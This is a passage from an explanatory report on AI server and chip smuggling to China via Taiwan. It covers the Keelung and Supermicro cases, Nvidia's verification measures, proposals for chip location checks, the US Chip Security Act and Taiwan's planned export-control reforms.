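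The July reports describe the whitelist as new, but Flying Tiger was allegedly on one a year earlier. Nvidia may have replaced an older list or extended the system to more countries. It is unclear whether Flying Tiger would have passed the new review.

In November, Nvidia reportedly went further and told foreign cloud providers that at least 51% of their revenue had to come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). That rule addresses Chinese companies renting chips abroad, and a buyer planning to export the hardware could easily satisfy it.

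On 30 November, a week after its board reinstated Huang as chief executive, Nvidia announced a wider set of changes. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia would recruit a chief compliance officer from outside the company, who would answer to both Huang and the board. Reporting directly to the board could help in a case like Keelung, where a manager allegedly told his superiors that the checks were complete, but only if the compliance staff gathered some evidence of their own. Nvidia also said that neoclouds outside the US would have to use its software for verifying where chips are.

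### Who is responsible when the checks fail?

Prosecutors say the defendants evaded rigorous controls, which makes Nvidia and Supermicro victims. The best argument for this view is that so many people, inside and outside the two companies, allegedly had to lie. Every company has to trust its managers to some extent. Nvidia also had little to gain from the order, which was worth perhaps $65 million. It takes in tens of billions of dollars a quarter and risks severe US penalties if its chips reach China.

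Critics of the companies point to their incentives. A seller gets paid whether a server stays in Taiwan or goes to Shanghai, and the harm from a bad sale falls mostly on others. Even if a scandal would hurt the company, a salesperson may still want the bonus from the sale. Sellers also decide how thoroughly to check their buyers, and those that check more than their competitors may lose business to them. On this view, an honest sales team that asked few questions might also have approved the Keelung order.

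Senators from both parties took up this criticism when Huang testified on 3 December. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, accused him of raising profits at the expense of national security and asked why the government had let him (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls, but he also said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

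Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang acknowledged for the first time that smuggling to China had occurred, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In March an Nvidia spokesperson had told Fortune (2026) that enforcement was "rigorous and effective" and that smuggling was a losing proposition.

The critics have the better case on the design of the checks. Nvidia and Supermicro may well be victims of their own employees under Taiwanese law, but that does not explain why nobody independent checked the evidence. The companies have a stronger argument that private firms cannot do the checking alone, because they cannot inspect a customer's bank account or follow a container through Indonesia. Business Today's *New rules of AI chip access* described the whitelist as a possible move from obeying export controls to policing access to AI computing, but a company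 that polices access still has an interest in the sale.

### How a chip can report its location

Several US lawmakers want a check that depends less on anyone's word. In the most discussed version, a chip answers a signal from a trusted "landmark" server whose position is known:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
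3. The server verifies the signature, which shows that the reply came from that particular chip.
4. The server measures how long the reply took.

The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, signals cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and they have to go there and back:

maximum distance = 200 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

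If a chip replies to a server in Taipei within one millisecond, it must be no more than about 100 kilometres away. Fuzhou, one of the nearest large cities in mainland China, is roughly 250 kilometres from Taipei, so a reply from there would take at least 2.5 milliseconds. A slow reply is weaker evidence of distance, because a busy network can also delay replies from a nearby chip. Smugglers can make a chip look further away than it is, but they can't make it look closer unless they extract its key.

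The key also makes it harder to substitute one machine for another. In the US case against Supermicro's co-founder, the accused allegedly moved serial-number labels onto dummy servers. A check on the chips themselves would detect that swap.

*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) says developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100, an older chip than the B300.

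### Could it have revealed the 74 servers?

A location check would probably have shown that the servers were missing from Chief Telecom's site, but not necessarily where they were. A server can't respond while it is packed in a shipping crate, and a Chinese buyer could keep it off the internet permanently. The lack of a response would have been the useful sign, but someone would have had to follow it up, because it can also have innocent causes, such as a delay in installing the power supply.

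How much this would have prevented depends on whether Supermicro waited for a result before each delivery. If the first two servers had failed to report from Taipei, it could have held back the other 128. The defendants might have anticipated this and run those two at the data centre to pass the check. Supermicro would then have delivered the next 64, and could have withheld the last delivery when they failed to report. Under such a rule, between two and 64 servers would have reached China instead of the alleged 74, and there would have been no third shipment for customs officers to intercept.

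Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025, lets operators monitor their chips and can confirm the identity of Blackwell-generation chips, including the B300. Converge Digest reported that the software is free and that its monitoring program reads data but doesn't change the machine's settings.

Flying Tiger would have had no reason to install the software voluntarily. The rule Nvidia announced in November might not have covered the company either, because it applies to neoclouds and Flying Tiger was a server seller that claimed to be buying for its own use. Nvidia would need to make the software mandatory for every large order, or at least for those that already require a site inspection.

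### Nvidia's position and the bill in Congress

Nvidia has long opposed building controls into its chips, with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The concern is that any hidden access gives hackers a target and makes foreign customers distrust the product. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the main bill by the Center for AI Safety, replied that the bill does not require kill switches or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside an approved area. Verifying a chip's location is much less intrusive than shutting it down, though the software has to be secure.

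There is also disagreement about whether chip tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) noted that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced that it now requires some customers to verify locations, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

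The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed two alternatives to signals from the chip: periodic audits at the approved site, or certification by an American company that keeps control of the chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post on the version a House committee passed in March 2026, Rehman (2026) objected that operators could prepare for "periodic" inspections, since these need not be unannounced. The staged visit to Chief Telecom lends some support to that objection.

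On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate banking committee, agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval congressional leaders needed. The measure was not yet law in early December. The March version covered transfers within a foreign country, such as a sale from Albatron to Flying Tiger, but gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. If the final text keeps that deadline, sellers may not have to comply until late 2027.

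## Taiwan's wider action against AI chip smuggling

Two months before the first searches in the Keelung case, US prosecutors announced a much larger one in which the servers also passed through Taiwan. In March 2026 the Department of Justice accused three people of conspiring to send AI servers to China without a US licence. Its announcement does not name the manufacturer, but news organisations identified it as Supermicro. The three are:

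- Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of the company
- Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office
- Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer"

The Chang in the US case worked for Supermicro, and US prosecutors described him as a fugitive. He is a different person from the Nvidia manager named Chang, who was indicted in Keelung and went into custody in July. Both cases involve Supermicro's staff in Taiwan, but they are separate, and the US announcement does not mention Flying Tiger, B300 servers or any of the Keelung defendants.

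### The US case against Liaw, Chang and Sun

According to the US indictment, the scheme worked like this:

1. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use.
2. The defendants and those executives prepared false records that named the company as the end user, so that Supermicro would approve the orders.
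3. Supermicro sent the servers, many of them assembled in the US, to its facilities in Taiwan and then on to the buyer in Southeast Asia.
4. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

The defendants allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of the real ones, to satisfy inspectors. Some stood in a rented warehouse that Supermicro audited in August 2025, a few weeks before the visit to Chief Telecom. Cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing dummies there before a later inspection by the US Commerce Department. They allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number labels and reattach them. The alleged deception in Keelung took less work because the inspection came before the delivery, so nobody had to produce any servers.

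Reports usually put the US case at $2.5 billion, the value of everything the Southeast Asian company bought from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025. The Department of Justice alleges that "massive quantities" went on to China, but it gives an amount only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when it says at least $510 million worth was sent there. The total sent to China could be anywhere between the two figures.

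Each defendant faces up to 20 years in prison if convicted of conspiring to violate US export control law, and up to five years on each of two other conspiracy charges. US authorities arrested Liaw and Sun in March. Liaw had pleaded not guilty by May, according to the Taipei Times. Ruei-Tsang Chang is a Taiwanese citizen. If he is in Taiwan, the US will struggle to put him on trial because it has no extradition treaty with Taiwan.

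### Pressure on the Taiwanese government

The US indictment was awkward for Taiwan because the servers had passed through the island and two of the three defendants were Taiwanese citizens, but prosecutors there had no obvious export offence to charge them with.

At a news conference soon afterwards, Lai Chung-chiang, convener of the Taiwan Economic Democracy Union (經濟民主連合), a Taipei think tank, argued that anyone who exported advanced chips to China without permission would only face a fine. He said prosecutors could bring criminal charges only if they proved that the seller knew the chips were for developing weapons. He compared this with maximum sentences of 20 years in the US and 10 in Japan, the Taipei Times reported. He wanted the government to list China as a restricted destination for high-end chips, and called on the Executive Yuan (Taiwan's cabinet) to explain its position.

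Lai blamed the gap on the government of Ma Ying-jeou, president from 2008 to 2016, which he said had taken China off the list of restricted destinations. The broadcaster PTS reported in *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國* (2026) that China is on the list, but only for 12 categories of chipmaking equipment. PTS's account is more precise, but under either account the criminal penalties for China don't cover AI chips.

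On 26 June, the union held a news conference with Chung Chia-pin, a lawmaker from the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP). They also criticised all four people who had run the trade agency since the DPP took power in 2016, according to Newtalk's *綠委偕民團再批經部未處理晶片走私制度漏洞* (2026). Chung said he would propose changes to the Foreign Trade Act.

### Why reports called Keelung the first crackdown

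When prosecutors announced the first three arrests in May, a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times called the case Taiwan's "first crackdown on semiconductor smuggling". Bloomberg counted at least seven AI chip smuggling cases in different countries, including the Taiwanese case, and said Taiwan had for years stayed out of others' arguments over AI chip exports.

Taiwan's prosecutors had already brought cases over stolen trade secrets, which concern technical knowledge leaving the island. The Keelung inquiry was new because it concerned finished machines allegedly sold on to China. The suspected offence in May was forgery, so the "crackdown" did not mean that Taiwan had started to enforce a ban of its own. Bloomberg noted that Taiwan, like other Asian governments, had long been reluctant to match the US restrictions on AI processors and was not doing so.

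### Controls on named companies

Taiwan's main step before 2026 was to restrict sales to particular buyers. In June 2025 the International Trade Administration added Huawei, which designs AI chips that compete with Nvidia's, and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, to its list of entities subject to strategic high-tech export controls. Taiwanese exporters now need government approval to supply them. President William Lai also promised in 2025 to address US concerns about Taiwan's export controls, without saying which ones.

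An exporter can easily get around a list of names by selling to an unlisted company that then resells the goods. In the Keelung case, the declared customer was a Taiwanese company, and the third delivery was allegedly bound for a company in Japan. Checking the customer's name would have revealed nothing wrong unless one of those companies had been on the list.

### The reform plans of 2026

On 9 June 2026, less than three weeks after the first Keelung arrests, Bloomberg reported that Taiwan was considering much stricter controls on AI chip sales to China. The aim was to give the authorities more legal tools against diversion, according to the Bloomberg story, which Taipei Times ran as *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). TechNews' *台灣強化高科技貨品出口管制，經濟部積極回應並更新實體清單* (2026) reported that the controls would cover AI chips above a certain level of computing power. The threshold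 would apply regardless of the buyer, as it does under the US rules.

The Ministry of Economic Affairs responded the same evening by publishing an updated entity list, a change to the existing system, and said it was still discussing controls on high-end chips with the US, according to the Central News Agency's *AI晶片輸中管制加嚴？經部* (2026). On 17 June the economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, told lawmakers that work on amending the law had begun. He promised to move quickly but said the security authorities, the science council and the finance ministry had to be consulted first, TechNews reported in *AI 晶片輸中管制加嚴，經長* (2026).

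In October Kung confirmed to Bloomberg that Taiwan planned to put AI servers and advanced chips on its control list. Once the measure takes effect, sending them to China without permission will be a crime under the Foreign Trade Act. He gave no starting date. *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實* (Liberty Times, 2026) added that the restrictions might cover all customers in China, not only blacklisted companies such as Huawei and SMIC.

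Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* reported a planned maximum sentence of five years, which the Act already sets for exports to restricted destinations. The ministry could therefore criminalise these exports by changing its lists, without waiting for the legislature to create a new offence.

Kung's plan to list AI servers weakly suggests that the Keelung servers did not already need a permit. Lai Chung-chiang said that advanced chips already counted as strategic high-tech commodities, but the ministry would have little reason to add AI servers to that list if it already covered them. However, Kung may have meant the narrower list of goods restricted for China.

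Lawmakers from the DPP want to go further. Their bill, which the legislature's economics committee discussed at a public hearing on 2 November, would add an Article 13-2 to the Foreign Trade Act. According to PTS, it would:

- restrict certain chips, key chipmaking materials, components and equipment
- raise the prison terms and fines
- prohibit exporters from avoiding the rules by sending goods through a third country
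- make it mandatory to confiscate unlawful gains

Some experts at the hearing doubted that a new article was necessary. Lin Ching-fu, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, argued that the ministry could do the same thing by publishing a separate list of high-tech goods controlled for China. Such a list is easier to update as chips improve. It also doesn't require opposition votes, which the DPP would need to pass its bill because it lacks a majority in the legislature. But a list cannot raise the maximum sentence or add the rules on third countries and confiscation.

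The legislature's legal research office had looked at a different weakness in July and recommended that controls apply earlier than they do now, according to Epoch Times Taiwan's *防戰略性高科技貨品繞道出口* (2026). The recommendation fits the Keelung case, in which Flying Tiger allegedly bought the servers inside Taiwan and customs officers had no role until someone tried to take them out of the country.

In early December 2026 the position was as follows:

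| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Approval needed to supply Huawei, SMIC and other listed entities | In force since 2025, list updated in June 2026 |
| Criminal penalties for sending chipmaking equipment to China without a permit | In force, 12 categories |
| AI servers and advanced chips added to the controls | Planned by the ministry, no starting date |
| Article 13-2, with heavier penalties and a rule on third countries | Proposed by lawmakers |
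| Controls that apply before goods reach customs | Recommended by the legislature's legal research office |

On 6 December, the ministry said it was "reviewing supporting measures to expand export controls on advanced chips" but gave no details, according to *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal*, an Agence France-Presse report in Hürriyet Daily News. Kung had told lawmakers almost six months earlier that work on the amendments had begun.

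### Commitments to the United States

The reform is partly the result of the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which Taiwan and the US signed in 2026. Under the agreement, the US cut its tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15% in return for commitments that included investment in the American technology industry. Kung has said that some of Taiwan's controls will correspond to American ones because of what Taiwan promised in the agreement.

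How closely Taiwan's rules will match US rules is not settled. Chuang (2026) reported in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* that the ministry planned to align Taiwan's rules with the US foreign direct product rule. At the November hearing, Trade Administration head Liu Wei-lien spoke more loosely of additional measures to keep advanced semiconductors and related equipment from reaching countries of concern.

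The ministry said in its December statement that it was also cooperating with the US on cases of AI servers illegally sent to China through other places, but it did not say whether these included the Keelung case. A legal assistance agreement in place since 2002 lets Taiwanese and US prosecutors request evidence from each other in criminal matters. The Keelung prosecutors could find American records of Supermicro's sales useful, and US investigators might want the messages recovered in Taiwan.

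Meanwhile, the US has tightened its rules on the countries along the route. In November its Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim final rule, which can take effect while the agency is still collecting comments. Companies now need a US licence to provide AI computing power to businesses in China, even from data centres elsewhere. DIGITIMES's *美國封鎖中國遠端AI算力 BIS新規將星馬5國列為高轉運風險* (2026) reported that the rule treats Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil as having a high risk of diversion.

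Indonesia was the alleged route for 50 of the 74 Keelung servers, so the rule would make that route harder to use. Japan and Taiwan are not on the list. A seller who again claimed, as in the Keelung case, that servers were for a Taiwanese end user and a Taiwanese data centre would not face the extra scrutiny applied to the five listed countries.

### Other Taiwanese cases

The Keelung case appears to be the only one in which Taiwanese prosecutors have publicly charged people over AI servers sent to China. PTS wrote in November that similar cases had emerged one after another, but it described only the Keelung case. It may have been counting the US case against Liaw, in which the servers also went through Taiwan, or inquiries that are not yet public. The ministry referred to cooperation on "such cases", so there could be such inquiries.

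More could come from Nvidia's own records. On 4 December the company said it was re-examining "certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan" for compliance with US rules. inews24's *엔비디아 대만 법인 직원 등 AI칩 中 밀수출로 기소돼* (2026) reports that the Japanese news agency Kyodo suggested the review might be connected with the Keelung servers. If so, Nvidia announced a fresh look at the order two days after its general counsel defended Chang under oath; otherwise, it has doubts about other Taiwanese shipments.

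### How large was the Keelung case?

Nobody knows how many AI chips smugglers have taken into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published one of the more careful estimates in June 2025. It put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. A month later, the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in the three months after the US tightened its export controls in spring 2025.

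The table compares these figures and the US case with the 74 servers allegedly sent to China in the Keelung case. It assumes that each server has eight chips and sells for $500,000 in the US and $1 million in China.

| Keelung figure | Compared with | Keelung as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 592 chips | 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 (median estimate) | 0.4% |
| 592 chips | 10,000 chips smuggled in 2024 (low estimate) | 6% |
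| $37 million at American prices | $2.5 billion of purchases in the US case | 1.5% |
| $37 million at American prices | $510 million allegedly diverted in a few weeks in the US case | 7% |
| $74 million at Chinese prices | $1 billion in three months of 2025 | 7% |

Counting chips somewhat understates the size of the case, because a B300 can perform more than twice as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, Nvidia's leading chip for most of 2024. Adjusting for that would raise the first share to about 1%. The estimates also cover earlier years, and smuggling may have grown or shrunk since.

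Even on the figures most favourable to the prosecutors, this case involved a small part of the trade. Stopping one seller of this size would not noticeably reduce the computing power available to Chinese AI companies. It could still matter to a single buyer, and to others in the trade who had assumed that nobody in Taiwan was investigating.

### The case for a stricter law

A specific export offence would be much easier to prove than breach of trust. Prosecutors would have to prove that the exporter knowingly sent controlled goods to China without a permit, but not that a company was harmed or that its staff were disloyal.

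Administrative fines are also so small beside the alleged profits that a seller could treat them as a business cost. The lawmakers' proposal to confiscate unlawful gains would probably deter sellers more than longer sentences would, because it would remove the profit.

Supporters also argue that Taiwan would be protecting itself. Huang Cheng-han, a researcher at the Economic Democracy Union, warned that advanced chips could strengthen China's armed forces, which threaten Taiwan, and help Chinese companies compete with Taiwanese ones. Lai Chung-chiang added that other countries might lose trust in Taiwan as a supplier if it could not control where its high-end chips went. That is a serious risk because Taiwan's economy depends heavily on making the world's AI hardware.

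The ministry's plan would not have covered everything in the Keelung case, however. It would apply most clearly to the 16 servers that allegedly went straight to China. For the 58 that went through Indonesia or Japan, prosecutors would have to prove that the exporters meant them for China all along, which is why the proposed rule on third countries matters. The 56 servers that customs officers stopped would fall outside the offence unless lawmakers also made attempts punishable.

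### The objections

Taiwan's leaders were uncomfortable with restricting the industry behind the world's fifth-largest stock market, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026). Exporters would have to check more customers and wait for more permits, and most of that burden would fall on honest companies. Academics have warned that chip controls could make Taiwan's 2027 economic growth less certain, PTS reported in *經濟部擬擴大高階晶片出口管制 龔明鑫* (2026).

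Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server manufacturer, has paused some orders for Southeast Asia, which accounts for 20% to 25% of its server business, while it waits for export permits, according to SunMedia's *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制 伺服器供應鏈啟動合規評估* (2026). SunMedia also reported that Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron were assessing the effect on their deliveries. Kung said on 8 December that the ministry had not heard of any Taiwanese companies delaying shipments, which seems to conflict with Gigabyte's account.

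But Gigabyte was reacting to the new US rule, not to anything Taiwan had done. A Taiwanese ban on sending B300 servers to China would cost law-abiding exporters little, because US rules already prohibit those sales. Cost is a much stronger objection to controls on shipments to third countries, where most customers are legitimate and every order might need a permit. Technology companies have asked the government to set up a scheme to certify supply chains without Chinese involvement, so that they know what to check. That would help, but certificates would have to be based on better evidence than the paperwork for Chief Telecom.

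China could also retaliate. In April it introduced rules that allow it to act against people and organisations abroad that help enforce foreign sanctions. Wu Chia-hsun, of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research in Taipei, warned that Taiwanese engineers working in cities such as Shanghai could face a greater risk of being prosecuted or stopped from leaving, according to SunMedia. A company might then have to break either Chinese or Taiwanese law. Chips and electronic components, the trade at stake, make up more than 80% of Taiwan's exports to China.

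Taiwan would also have to settle who decides what counts as a crime. The US changed its own limit several times in 2025 and 2026. If Taiwan copied each change automatically, a Taiwanese exporter could face prison for a sale that Washington might approve a few months later as part of a trade deal. On the related question of blacklisted companies, a researcher quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) recommended that Taiwan review the companies the US listed before 2022 and close the gaps in its own controls, but not adopt every US listing automatically.

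The same approach could work for chips. Taiwan could set its own performance threshold, justify it by its own security needs and review it when the US changed its rules. Exporters would then have to follow two sets of limits whenever the two governments disagreed.
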